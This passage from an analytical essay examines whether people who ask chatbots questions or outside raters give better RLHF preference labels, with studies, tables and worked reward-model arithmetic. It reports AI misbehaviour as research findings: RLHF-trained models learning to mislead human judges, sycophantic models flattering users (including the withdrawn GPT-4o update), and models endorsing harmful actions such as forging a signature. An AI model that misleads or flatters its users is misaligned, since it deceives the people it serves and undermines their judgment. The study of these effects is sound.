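| Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | 72.8% and 77.8% | 89.8% |
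| Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% and 83.1% | 79.4% |
| VisionArena, without ties | 72% | 77% |
| BigCodeArena | 80.4% and 86.0% | 83.2% |

Chiang and colleagues gave graduate students 160 Chatbot Arena comparisons to label. The students didn't know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each comparison, checking facts with a search engine. Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) had three doctoral students label 100 comparisons from *VisionArena*, which contains conversations that include images. *BigCodeArena* lets users run the code that the models write. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked two experienced programmers to run the code from 470 of its sessions and vote within ten minutes.

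The agreement rates from Chatbot Arena are probably less impressive than they look, although they are similar to the others. GPT-4-Turbo was much stronger than Llama-2-13B, and users preferred it in 81.2% of the comparisons, while the first expert preferred it in 89.4%. If there were no ties, randomly shuffling their votes would still produce about 75% agreement, slightly more than the actual 72.8%. Ties could lower the chance figure, so the users and the expert may still have shared more than a preference for GPT-4-Turbo. But agreement in such a one-sided contest is weak evidence about whether outsiders understand what a particular asker wants.

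The BigCodeArena results show a closer match. Zhuo and colleagues report chance-corrected agreement of 0.61 and 0.72 between the original voters and the experts, and 0.67 between the experts, so the experts matched the voters about as well as they matched each other. This may be partly because both groups could run the programs and see whether they worked. Some voters were also volunteers whom the researchers had recruited and asked to try varied prompts, so they may have had little private context.

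VisionArena, like TREC, shows closer agreement on rankings than on individual items. Chou and colleagues also had experts label a larger set of 516 responses and used these labels to score the models. These scores correlated at 0.88 with the scores from users' votes, and both ranked the models in a similar order. With ties included, users and experts had agreed on only 56% of individual comparisons.

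Researchers generally treat such results as evidence that the users' votes are good. Chiang and colleagues go further and attribute most of the gap between user–expert and expert–expert agreement to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. This may well be true, since the experts checked facts and most users probably didn't, but the agreement rates can't show it.

Suppose both experts choose answer A and the user chooses B. The user may have missed a false date in B that both experts found, or the experts may have thought A was more helpful because they didn't know the user had already tried what it suggests. In either case, the experts agree with each other more than with the user. Counting the disagreement as the user's mistake assumes that the experts were right, which the comparison would need to establish.

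The reasoning is circular, and it penalizes the votes that only an asker could cast. If users often made good use of private context, experts would disagree with them more, and the users' votes would look worse. The votes look best when outsiders would have made the same choices, but then a developer gains little from having the asker judge.

Experts don't always agree with each other more than they agree with users. In comparisons of GPT-4-Turbo with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the second expert agreed with users more often than with the first expert. One of the BigCodeArena experts also agreed more with the original voters than with the other expert. These differences are small and may be due to chance, but they don't fit the simple view that experts know the right answer and users sometimes miss it.

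To find out who was right, researchers could show the user the false date and ask whether it changes their vote. If it does, the first vote was probably a mistake. Researchers could also tell the experts what the user had already tried and ask them to judge again. If the experts switch, they had been missing context that only the user had. Google's experiment avoided the problem because the researchers had made one list worse before anyone judged it.

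### Authors who label their own feelings

For some questions, the person who wrote a text is a much better authority than an outsider. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, 123 social media users labeled the emotions in 729 of their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Outsiders then labeled the same posts. On average across the emotions, outsiders of the same age group, gender and race as the author identified 29% of the labels that authors had chosen, while outsiders who differed on at least two of these traits identified 24%.

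In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, language models found 50% of the emotions, and their labels were about as likely to be correct as the human outsiders' labels. A more thorough reader could therefore have inferred some of the emotions that the human outsiders missed. With so many categories to choose from, a busy annotator may have stopped after the most obvious emotion.

For each of 1,400 product reviews, Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Understanding Annotator Perception*, compared two readers' guesses about the writer's feelings and intentions with what the writer felt and intended. The match was moderate at best. Readers judged fairly well how pleasant the experience had been, and were worst at judging how much the writer attributed it to circumstances. For intentions, such as whether the writer would buy the product again, the correlation was 0.47.

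Both studies asked people to look back on something. Ma, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Authors Should Annotate*, instead had a commercial chatbot ask its users short questions during the conversation, such as how urgently they wanted to buy something. They report that users labeled their own sentiment better than crowdworkers or a hand-picked expert did. Three of the researchers are from the company that runs the chatbot, which sells product recommendations, so they have an interest in this result. The researchers acknowledge that self-reports depend on the wording and timing of the question.

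None of these studies is about choosing between two answers. Someone can misjudge whether a writer was sad or relieved and still pick the reply the writer would prefer. The results apply most directly to conversations where a good answer depends on noticing how the person feels, as in the emotional half of DUO.

### What widens the gap

Outsiders match askers worst when the answers are close, but private context doesn't explain all of that mismatch. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their own comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

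These figures suggest a limit on how often any outsider could match the asker's choice. The formula that linked agreement to individual choices for InstructGPT's labelers also applies to one person choosing twice. It implies that people pick the answer they usually prefer about 85% of the time when the preference is strong and 71% when it is slight. An outsider who knew which answer each person usually prefers would match a single vote only that often. These numbers are very rough because they come from ten people, but they make the 72% to 86% agreement between users and experts look less like a failure by either side.

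Two answers can be easy to tell apart even when the models behind them are equally good. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) looks at how evenly people's votes divide between pairs of models. Near-ties made up 41% of pairs in BigCodeArena and 17.6% in Chatbot Arena, but users and experts still agreed more about code. Two models can split the votes evenly because each writes a working program about half the time, and anyone who runs both programs can see which one works. An outside rater has no such test for a message to someone's sister.

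Outside raters also match the person who asked less closely when the prompt is ambiguous, and explaining the prompt only partly helps. Parry and colleagues wrote down a purpose for each of three queries and had annotators judge by it. Agreement improved but still varied greatly between queries, and they concluded that the wording of the query mattered more than the explanation.

How closely outsiders match also depends on who they are. People who shared an author's age group, gender and race identified the author's emotions slightly better than people who didn't, and task experts agreed more than other outsiders did with the judges who had written the TREC topics. A developer can hire raters for their expertise or background, but can't hire them to have the asker's private context.

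Personalization will probably make private context more important. The lists in Google's experiment were the same for everyone. Chouldechova and Mease expected a larger gap once search engines adapted results to a person's location, history and contacts, perhaps large enough to make outsiders' judgments useless for many experiments. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can adapt its answers too. If it keeps a message short because the user once said their sister hates a fuss, a rater who sees only the latest prompt may mark the answer down as cold.

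## Where the person who asked is the worse judge

A person who asks for a message apologizing to their sister knows how she is likely to take it, so it makes sense to let them choose the draft. They have less of an advantage when they ask whether a mole looks dangerous, because they don't know the answer, or whether they were right to shout at their sister, because they want a particular answer. They may also rate advice before finding out whether it works, or become harder to please as chatbots improve.

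An outside rater might avoid some of these errors. But a developer who lets the rater overrule the asker needs a standard other than the asker's own choice for judging that the asker was wrong.

### Answers the asker can't check

Someone who asks how to report a foreign pension on a tax return can tell whether the reply is clear and polite, but probably not whether it is right. If two replies disagree, the person will tend to pick the more convincing one.

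RLHF can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people typically three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long texts were correct, then compared their verdicts with reference answers. For the questions, the training reward was based on Chatbot Arena. RLHF didn't make the model better at the tasks, but the share of its wrong answers that people judged correct rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs.

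Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly, and people approve 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Its overall approval is 65%. If training raises approval of the wrong answers to 60%, overall approval goes up to 75%, though the model is still right only half the time.

The judges in this experiment were outside raters, so outsiders may not catch what askers miss. Someone who knows no more than the asker and has five minutes to decide can be misled by the same confident writing. Expertise and time to look things up do help, and the experts caught factual errors that Arena voters had probably missed.

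Overruling the asker is easiest to justify when they prefer a factually wrong answer. Someone who asks about a tax rule wants to know what the rule is, so an expert who rejects the false answer they chose still serves their purpose. But if both answers state the rule correctly and the asker prefers the shorter one, the expert has no special reason to disagree.

Real users also give good ratings to conversations that mislead them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to classify more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was above average when the transcript suggested that the user had adopted a false belief because of the conversation. The AI model had only the transcript, so it may have misjudged some of these beliefs. But the overall result is unsurprising, since people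 can't mark an answer down for a falsehood they believe.

### Answers that take the asker's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people in the United States discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. To find them, the researchers asked 1,713 people whether they had experienced something "very similar" to any of four situations, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business, and turned away the 881 who hadn't (Cheng and colleagues, 2025 preprint).

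Each participant exchanged eight rounds of messages with one of two versions of GPT-4o, chosen at random. One version was told to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

| What participants rated | Approving version compared with disapproving version |
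|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | 0.46 points higher (9%) |
| Likelihood of using the model again for similar questions | 0.61 points higher (13%) |
| How right they had been in the conflict | 1.03 points higher (25%) |
| Willingness to apologize, make things better or change their behavior | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

The experiment doesn't quite show that people reward bad advice. Nobody knew who had been right in these conflicts, and the disapproving version condemned everyone, including people who had behaved well. Someone whose friend had treated them badly would be correct to give that version a low rating. The researchers also had no neutral version for comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

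Two further experiments, with 1,605 participants, used four posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers vote on whether the author was at fault. GPT-4o had sided with all four authors, but the voters had found them at fault. Participants imagined that they were the author and, without knowing how the forum had voted, read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what the author had done. They again rated the approving replies higher for quality, by 0.64 points in one experiment and 0.90 in the other. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. After a disapproving reply, 75% of the letters included an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after an approving one.

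These participants were outside raters told to imagine themselves as the person who wrote the post, and doing so seems to have given them that person's bias. The Reddit voters, who judged as themselves, had reached the opposite verdict. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers chose posts that voters had condemned. Still, telling raters to judge as if they were the asker may work well when the asker wants a message to a sister, but badly when the asker wants a judgment about a quarrel with her.

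Forum voters aren't neutral either. They read only one side of the dispute, and they may share norms that the people involved don't hold. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the second problem, though they got similar results when they used crowdworkers' judgments instead.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which trusting users over outsiders went wrong. In late April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. In small tests before the release, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' judgment and released it. The company started withdrawing the update about four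 days after the rollout began, and later called the launch "the wrong call".

So the outsiders were right, but only vaguely. They hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI also believes that several changes together caused the sycophancy, so users' ratings may not be the only cause.

Other evidence suggests that people return to agreeable models because of how the conversation feels. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week study in which 1,364 people were assigned to discuss personal matters with an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI, or to use no AI. People usually prefer to take such matters to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those given the agreeable AI than among those given the neutral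 one. Feeling understood statistically accounted for more than half of the difference, while becoming more certain of one's views did not explain it.

Feeling understood is a real benefit, which makes it harder to say what the asker gets wrong. A developer could mark down agreeable answers because they are unfair to the other person, harm the asker in the long run, or lead the asker to act against their own values. A rater would need to know which of these standards to apply. Sharma and colleagues favor the asker's own values. They warn that an AI that replaces a user's value judgments with its own can disempower the user, even if it means well. An outside rater who thinks everyone in a quarrel should apologize could disempower the asker in the same way.

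### Emotional support, as experts and lay people judge it

In *What Users Cannot See*, a study of answers to people in distress, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reply to 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The model replied to each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

The researchers scored the replies for soothing, reframing and endorsing. If someone writes that their sister ruined a family dinner, a reply can soothe them by saying it makes sense to be hurt, reframe the event by suggesting the sister was under strain, or endorse their view by agreeing that she is selfish. The friend and therapist versions both soothed more than the ordinary one, but the friend version endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist version did the opposite. These differences were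 small, roughly a tenth to a fifth of a standard deviation.

Two groups of people and one group of AI models scored the replies. The last column runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

| Judges | People or models? | Replies judged | Agreement with each other on endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 | AI models | 8,930 | 0.75, measured on 89 replies |
| Two annotators from a university counseling program | People with clinical training | 60 | 0.40 |
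| 94 US adults from Prolific | Lay people | 90 | 0.08 |

The lay raters found the three versions about equally helpful, giving the friend 2.87 out of 4, the therapist 2.78 and the ordinary version 2.73. They also missed much of the endorsement, even though the questionnaire had a direct question about it. Of the 30 instances that both clinically trained annotators marked, a majority of the lay raters caught 18, or 60%. With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%.

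The lay raters read strangers' posts and the replies to those posts, so their judgments were third-party, although the title suggests they were users. The experiment is therefore better evidence against relying on ordinary outside raters than against relying on askers. A person in distress might notice endorsement even less, because they already believe what the reply endorses, but Chi and colleagues didn't test this.

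The clinically trained annotators are a better choice for judging whether a reply endorses the user's view, but their agreement of 0.40 shows that even they found this hard. The two AI models each matched the annotators' average scores fairly well, at 0.63 and 0.65, which makes it practical to check thousands of replies. However, AI judges could miss the same problems as the model that wrote the replies.

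None of this shows that endorsement hurts anyone. Chi and colleagues didn't track what happened to the people who wrote the posts, and they point out that agreement can be the right response to someone who has suffered an injustice. The annotators' training helps them recognize endorsement, but a developer still has to decide when it is unwelcome.

### Ratings given before the result

A user usually rates advice before acting on it, so the rating depends on how well they expect the advice to work. The answer itself can raise that expectation. In simplified form,

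immediate rating ≈ p × (value if it works) + (1 − p) × (value if it fails)

where p is the probability of success that the user has in mind after reading the answer.

Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of those on offer has it. A television that meets the need is worth 1 to them, one that doesn't is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. One chatbot falsely says that a certain model has 8K. The shopper is 90% sure this is true, so they buy that model, expecting a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If a second chatbot tells them the truth instead, they buy nothing and get 0. Right after the conversation, the shopper would prefer the false answer, 0.8 to 0, but once the television arrives without 8K, they would prefer the true one, because the false answer left them with −1.

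*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training two shopping chatbots from the same small Llama model, one on ratings given right after the conversation and the other on ratings given after the rater had learned how the purchase turned out. A larger language model played the customer and gave all the training ratings.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to try the chatbots. Each person received a shopping requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about three products whose features were hidden. They decided whether to buy one, then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

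| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The last row uses a fixed formula. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scores 0.8.

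Before they saw the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost the same. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had little reason to prefer the chatbot that gave much better advice. The setting was artificial, since participants didn't need a television and lost no money. The outcome was also unusually clear, whereas people who ask for advice about a career or a marriage may never learn how a different choice would have turned out.

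Real delays have produced milder changes. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people who had set goals with a chatbot were 0.86 standard deviations more willing to recommend the experience than a control group was. Two weeks later the gap had shrunk to 0.32, so the chatbot was still ahead, but by less than the first ratings suggested.

An early rating may sometimes be too low. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), one session with a chatbot that challenged people's beliefs about a breakup reduced their distress seven days later, compared with a group that only filled in questionnaires. Some participants found the chatbot's directness uncomfortable and could have rated it lower during the session for that reason, though it isn't clear whether they later benefited.

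Some of the ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied came from people who had already acted on Claude's help. Users sometimes sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then came back and said they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Conversations in which users had acted against their own values like this received far fewer thumbs up than average, partly because regret was one of the signs the AI classifier used to identify them. But people who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, even though some had acted on those beliefs. Learning the result corrects a person's rating only if they recognize that something went wrong.

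An outsider who rates the same advice immediately is also predicting the result. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) has experts rank four pieces of advice while imagining that the person follows each one "consistently over the next few months". Experts may well predict better than the asker, and they have less reason to hope that an easy plan will work. But a false claim about a television would mislead them too unless they could look up its specifications.

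When the asker's first judgment is unreliable, the best replacement is usually the asker's own later judgment. The asker still has the private context, and relying on their later judgment needs less justification than applying an outsider's standard. But people can still underrate good advice in hindsight. Someone who takes an umbrella because a chatbot correctly reported a 70% chance of rain may be annoyed to have carried it all day in the sun.

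### Standards that rise while the model stays the same

Askers can also change their standards between ratings. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu examined 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models whose versions never changed.

For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But when voters chose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

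Both results make sense if a voter first asks whether either answer is good enough. Suppose answer A deserves a 6 and answer B a 5. A voter who accepts anything above 5.5 picks A. A year later the same voter expects at least a 7 and clicks "both are bad", although A is still better than B.

To check whether people had simply started asking harder questions, the researchers adjusted for the language, difficulty and length of the prompts and for whether the conversation had several turns. The rise was nearly as large, at 1.57 points a month. It also appeared among people who voted over a long period, at 1.90 points a month, so new and fussier visitors can't account for all of it. (The data identify voters by network address, so a few "people" may be households or offices.) The later someone first voted, the more likely they also were to reject both answers on that first vote.

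Unlike the unstable ratings in PRISM, this change goes in one direction and doesn't average out. Whether it makes askers worse judges depends on what they are judging. They could no longer reliably tell whether a model had declined, but they could still consistently tell which of two models was better. Their new standards may even be better if they had learned to spot flaws they used to miss, but it's unclear from the votes whether they were reading more closely or expecting more.

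Outside raters use chatbots too, so their standards could rise in the same way, but a developer can give them the same saved answers every few months and measure the change. Chen and colleagues did something similar with askers' votes. For each of 18 models, they estimated the monthly rise from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. The average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer can therefore correct most of the drift without replacing the askers, but should also keep the uncorrected figure if the goal is to know whether people are satisfied today.

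### Requests that could harm someone else

In all the cases so far, the asker may be wrong about what is true or what is good for them. Someone who asks for help forging a signature may be right about both. They can check that the forgery works, use it and still be pleased a year later, so they would still rate the answer highly with better information and more time. The answer is objectionable because it harms someone else, who never rates it.

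Cheng and colleagues collected 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions from an advice forum. In one, a person was considering copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work. On average, the 11 AI models they tested endorsed the action in 47% of the replies that took a clear position. But the typical model took a clear position on only about 1,400 of the statements, so it endorsed the action outright in roughly a tenth of its replies.

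A developer needs an outside standard for such requests, and OpenAI's account of its release process shows one way to apply it. Before letting a small group of users try a new model, the company ran safety checks, mostly for direct harm by malicious users. It couldn't release a model that failed these checks, even if users liked it. In April 2025 OpenAI had no check for sycophancy that could block a release, and it launched a model partly because users approved of it.

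Outsiders don't always agree on what counts as harmful. Two research assistants checked 388 of Cheng and colleagues' statements and agreed on 85% of them. One thought 85% of the statements described actions that would be harmful to endorse, and the other thought 97% did. InstructGPT's labelers had a related difficulty guessing how people would use a text. Someone has to write a rule about forged signatures, but raters can then apply it more consistently than a general instruction to avoid harm.

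Quarrels fall between the two kinds of case. The asker has a legitimate interest in feeling better, and the other person has an interest in a fair hearing or an apology. Cheng and colleagues found that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. An asker who rates such a reply highly may be right that it comforted them, but the other person, such as a sister they shouted at, doesn't get to rate it.

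## What a reward model learns from each kind of label

A reward model takes only a prompt and an answer as input, so if two people with very different sisters type the same request about their sisters, it gives each answer the same score for both people. If they judge the answers themselves, their labels reflect their private context, but the reward model has no input that identifies which person gave each label.

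*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't part of the reward model's input. In a typical dataset, hidden context includes the asker's private context, the rater's identity and the standard the rater judged by. The reward model can only learn an average over these.

### The message to a sister, with numbers

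The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people type the same request for a message telling their sister they can't come on Saturday. Of these, 700 prefer A, the short message, and 300 prefer B, the long, warm one. If they all judge for themselves and make no mistakes, 70% of the labels favor A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting score gap is the logarithm of the odds:

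r_A − r_B = ln(0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 0.85

First-person labels therefore estimate the share of askers who prefer A. The reward gap of 0.85 looks like a mild preference for A, although each of the 1,000 people may strongly prefer A or B. Even if every label is correct, the reward model scores A higher for the 300 people who want B.

Labels from outside raters estimate something else. They give the share of raters who think A is better or, under a perspective instruction, the share who think the asker would pick A. Suppose the raters have a few clues about each asker, such as a short profile that the developer doesn't pass on to the reward model, and they read each asker correctly 80% of the time. They pick A for 80% of the people who want it and, by mistake, for 20% of the people who don't:

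0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.62

The gap shrinks to ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.49, but A still wins.

Now suppose the raters wrongly assume that anyone who wants help with such a message is worried about hurting their sister, so only 40% of them pick A. The gap becomes ln(0.40 / 0.60), or about −0.41, and training pushes the model toward the message that most askers don't want.

The clues matter in the 80% case because raters who see only the same words 1,000 times can't tell the askers apart. They predict best by picking A every time, which is right for 70% of askers. Every label then favors A, so the data look as though nobody wants B, and the fitted gap grows until some other part of training limits it.

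### Noise and shared error

Collecting more comparisons doesn't fix either mistake. With the raters who are right 80% of the time, the measured share for A would usually fall between about 52% and 72% with 100 labels, and between about 61% and 63% with 10,000. The estimate gets more precise, but it approaches 62% rather than 70%.

If raters misread askers at the same rate, e, in both directions, and p is the share of askers who prefer A, then

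share of labels for A = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

This has the same form as Cai and Li's formula for inattentive users. Errors pull the share toward one half, but A stays ahead as long as e is below 50%. A developer who knew that e was 20% could recover the true share, since (0.62 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.70. To learn e, the developer would need some askers' own choices to compare with the raters'. The developer also couldn't detect a shared error from the labels alone, because a 40% share for A could come from raters who misread their askers or from askers who mostly want B.

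Having several raters judge each item reduces the effect of independent mistakes but can worsen a shared one. If three raters make independent mistakes, their majority reads the asker correctly about 90% of the time, and the gap recovers from 0.49 to 0.66. If the shared picture leads each rater to pick A only 40% of the time, the majority picks A only 35% of the time, and the gap worsens from −0.41 to −0.61.

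The next stage of training magnifies whatever gap the reward model has learned. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out the standard result for a model trained as far as its penalty for drifting allows:

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / λ)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model can write only these two messages and starts out equally likely to write either.

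| Who labels | Labels for A | Score gap | Model writes A, λ = 1 | Model writes A, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askers | 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 99% |
| Outsiders, right 80% of the time | 62% | 0.49 | 62% | 92% |
| Outsiders with a shared mistaken picture | 40% | −0.41 | 40% | 12% |

When the penalty is weak, the outsiders with random errors produce almost the same model as the askers, while the outsiders with the mistaken picture produce nearly the opposite model. In this case, the direction of the raters' errors matters much more than their frequency.

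Real reward models learn from patterns across thousands of prompts rather than fitting each prompt separately, so if raters consistently favor warm wording, the reward model will probably favor it on prompts that no rater judged. Errors that favor warmth on some prompts and brevity on others are more likely to cancel out.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect a different kind of shared error, in which raters under sustained stress come to prefer comforting answers. Nobody has yet tested this on preference data, but their arithmetic applies more widely. If 20% of labels come from people whose chance of picking the comforting answer is 15 points higher than usual, an even split becomes 53 to 47 in favor of the comforting answer. That adds only 0.12 to the score gap, but with λ at 0.1 it more than triples the odds of the comforting answer.

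A large workforce may provide less information than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters are divided into groups of 200, and the judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Outside raters who work for the same vendor under the same instructions could easily be this similar, though nobody has measured the correlation for RLHF.

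Askers can share an error too, such as preferring replies that take their side. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that whether RLHF makes a model more or less sycophantic depends on whether, among answers the model already tends to write, those that endorse the user's belief get higher rewards. This holds whether the bias came from askers or from outsiders.

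### When the popular answer isn't the most useful one

A reward model can predict askers' votes correctly on average and still lead to a poor result. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps American high school students apply to college and is trained on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students, so training teaches the assistant to mention it less. This slightly improves the answers for most students but badly hurts those who needed the money.

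Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning the grant adds an average of 1.2 units per student, but 80% of first-person labels go against it, which gives a reward gap of about −1.39. Outside raters could do better here. A college counselor considering everyone who might ask the question would probably include the grant, much as a rater following Harsanyi's method weighs how much each person gains.

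Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a reward model ranks answers by how often people choose them over the alternatives. Voting theorists call this a Borda count. It gives the same order as average benefit if the hidden context affects all the answers in a similar way. But no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't record how much the person cares.

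A single reward model represents the tastes of one person, whom Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They calculate how badly a model trained for this user could serve real users. Suppose each person contributes one comparison and would pick a perfect answer over a worthless one about 99% of the time. Then no training method can guarantee more than about 40% of the highest possible average satisfaction, and ordinary RLHF guarantees even less. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much satisfaction a typical chatbot loses.

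Averaging causes similar problems when labels follow different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's data, which has one set of labels for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They gave reward models pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both.

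The same would happen if a developer pooled first-person and third-party labels without marking which were which. If half the labels about the sister came from askers and half from outsiders with the mistaken picture, A would get 55% of the labels and the gap would be 0.20, which matches neither group.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of one. In one version, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. A drop like this can be a sign that something hidden is affecting the labels, but it doesn't identify the cause. It would be simpler to record who wrote each prompt and which criteria the rater was told to use.

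### Prompts with more than one reasonable reading

Developers often treat disagreement between raters as noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for its causes in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where several outside raters had judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better, and at least one had more than a slight preference, on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and labeled the causes, allowing more than one per disagreement.

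| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt left the task unclear | 20% | 22% |
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One unclear prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which is a kind of database software. One answer described what such a server does, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the prompt. The person who typed it presumably knew which they meant, so a first-person label would show which answer that person wanted. But someone else might type the same words and mean the other, and the reward model would have to average over both people's preferences.

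Unclear prompts directly account for only about a fifth of the disagreements. But many of the disagreements about length may have a similar cause, since askers seldom specify how much detail they want.

An ideal reward model would give nearly equal scores to two answers when opinion is evenly split, but the models that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested did not. One, trained on combined ratings from HelpSteer2, predicted a difference of 1.57 points between two answers when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 when raters strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 when most raters called a tie. Combining several ratings into one label removes the evidence of a split, but reward models trained on every individual rating also failed to distinguish divided opinion from agreement. The score gaps in the sister example therefore assume a perfect fit, and a real reward model may favor one answer much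 more strongly.

### When the model has information about the user

A developer can reduce the averaging by adding information about the asker to the reward model's input. Suppose that for 400 of the 1,000 askers, a chatbot has saved a note that their sister hates a fuss. Of those 400, 380 prefer A, and of the other 600, 320 do. The reward model can then learn a gap of 2.94 for askers with the note and 0.13 for the rest, instead of 0.85 for everyone.

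An outside rater who reads the note could also choose A, but can't tell whether the note is true, whether it still applies or whether the asker wants the chatbot to use it. Who provides the label therefore matters more once a model adapts its answers to the user, because the labels then have to cover how the model uses that person's information as well as how good the answer is.

The information an AI model infers about a user is often wrong. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), a model inferred facts about people from their real conversations with chatbots. In more than half of the cases that annotators found doubtful, the model had generalized from too little evidence, for instance by inferring that someone was learning French because they had once asked for a translation. In others it had mistaken fiction for fact. For example, it attributed five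 years of marketing experience to a user based on a made-up cover letter. The user could correct either error immediately, while an outsider has to guess from the transcript.

The researchers paired these facts with unrelated prompts from another dataset and had five AI models write a personalized answer to each. Three annotators judged 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than generic ones. AI judges rated the personalized answers higher than people did. Some AI judges rewarded an answer merely for mentioning a fact about the user, with an opening such as "Given your interest in machine learning". Such mentions made almost no difference to the human annotators.

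These annotators read facts about other people, who had never asked the questions. Zhang, Liu and August say that the user should ideally be the judge. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this by having 87 participants compare pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair drew on their saved memories. Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9% of the time, and judged the two about equal the rest of the time. When the researchers told the models to use memories wherever possible, participants preferred the answer with memories 34.6% of the time and the one without 49.3% of the time.

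When participants clearly preferred one answer, they chose the one with memories 45% of the time. Two automated judges that could read the same memories chose it 67% and 81% of the time. A reward model trained on participants' choices predicted other participants' choices with 72.8% accuracy, compared with 55% for always picking the answer without memories. It relied most on headings and length, but it also learned to give lower scores to answers that assumed more about the user than the question justified.

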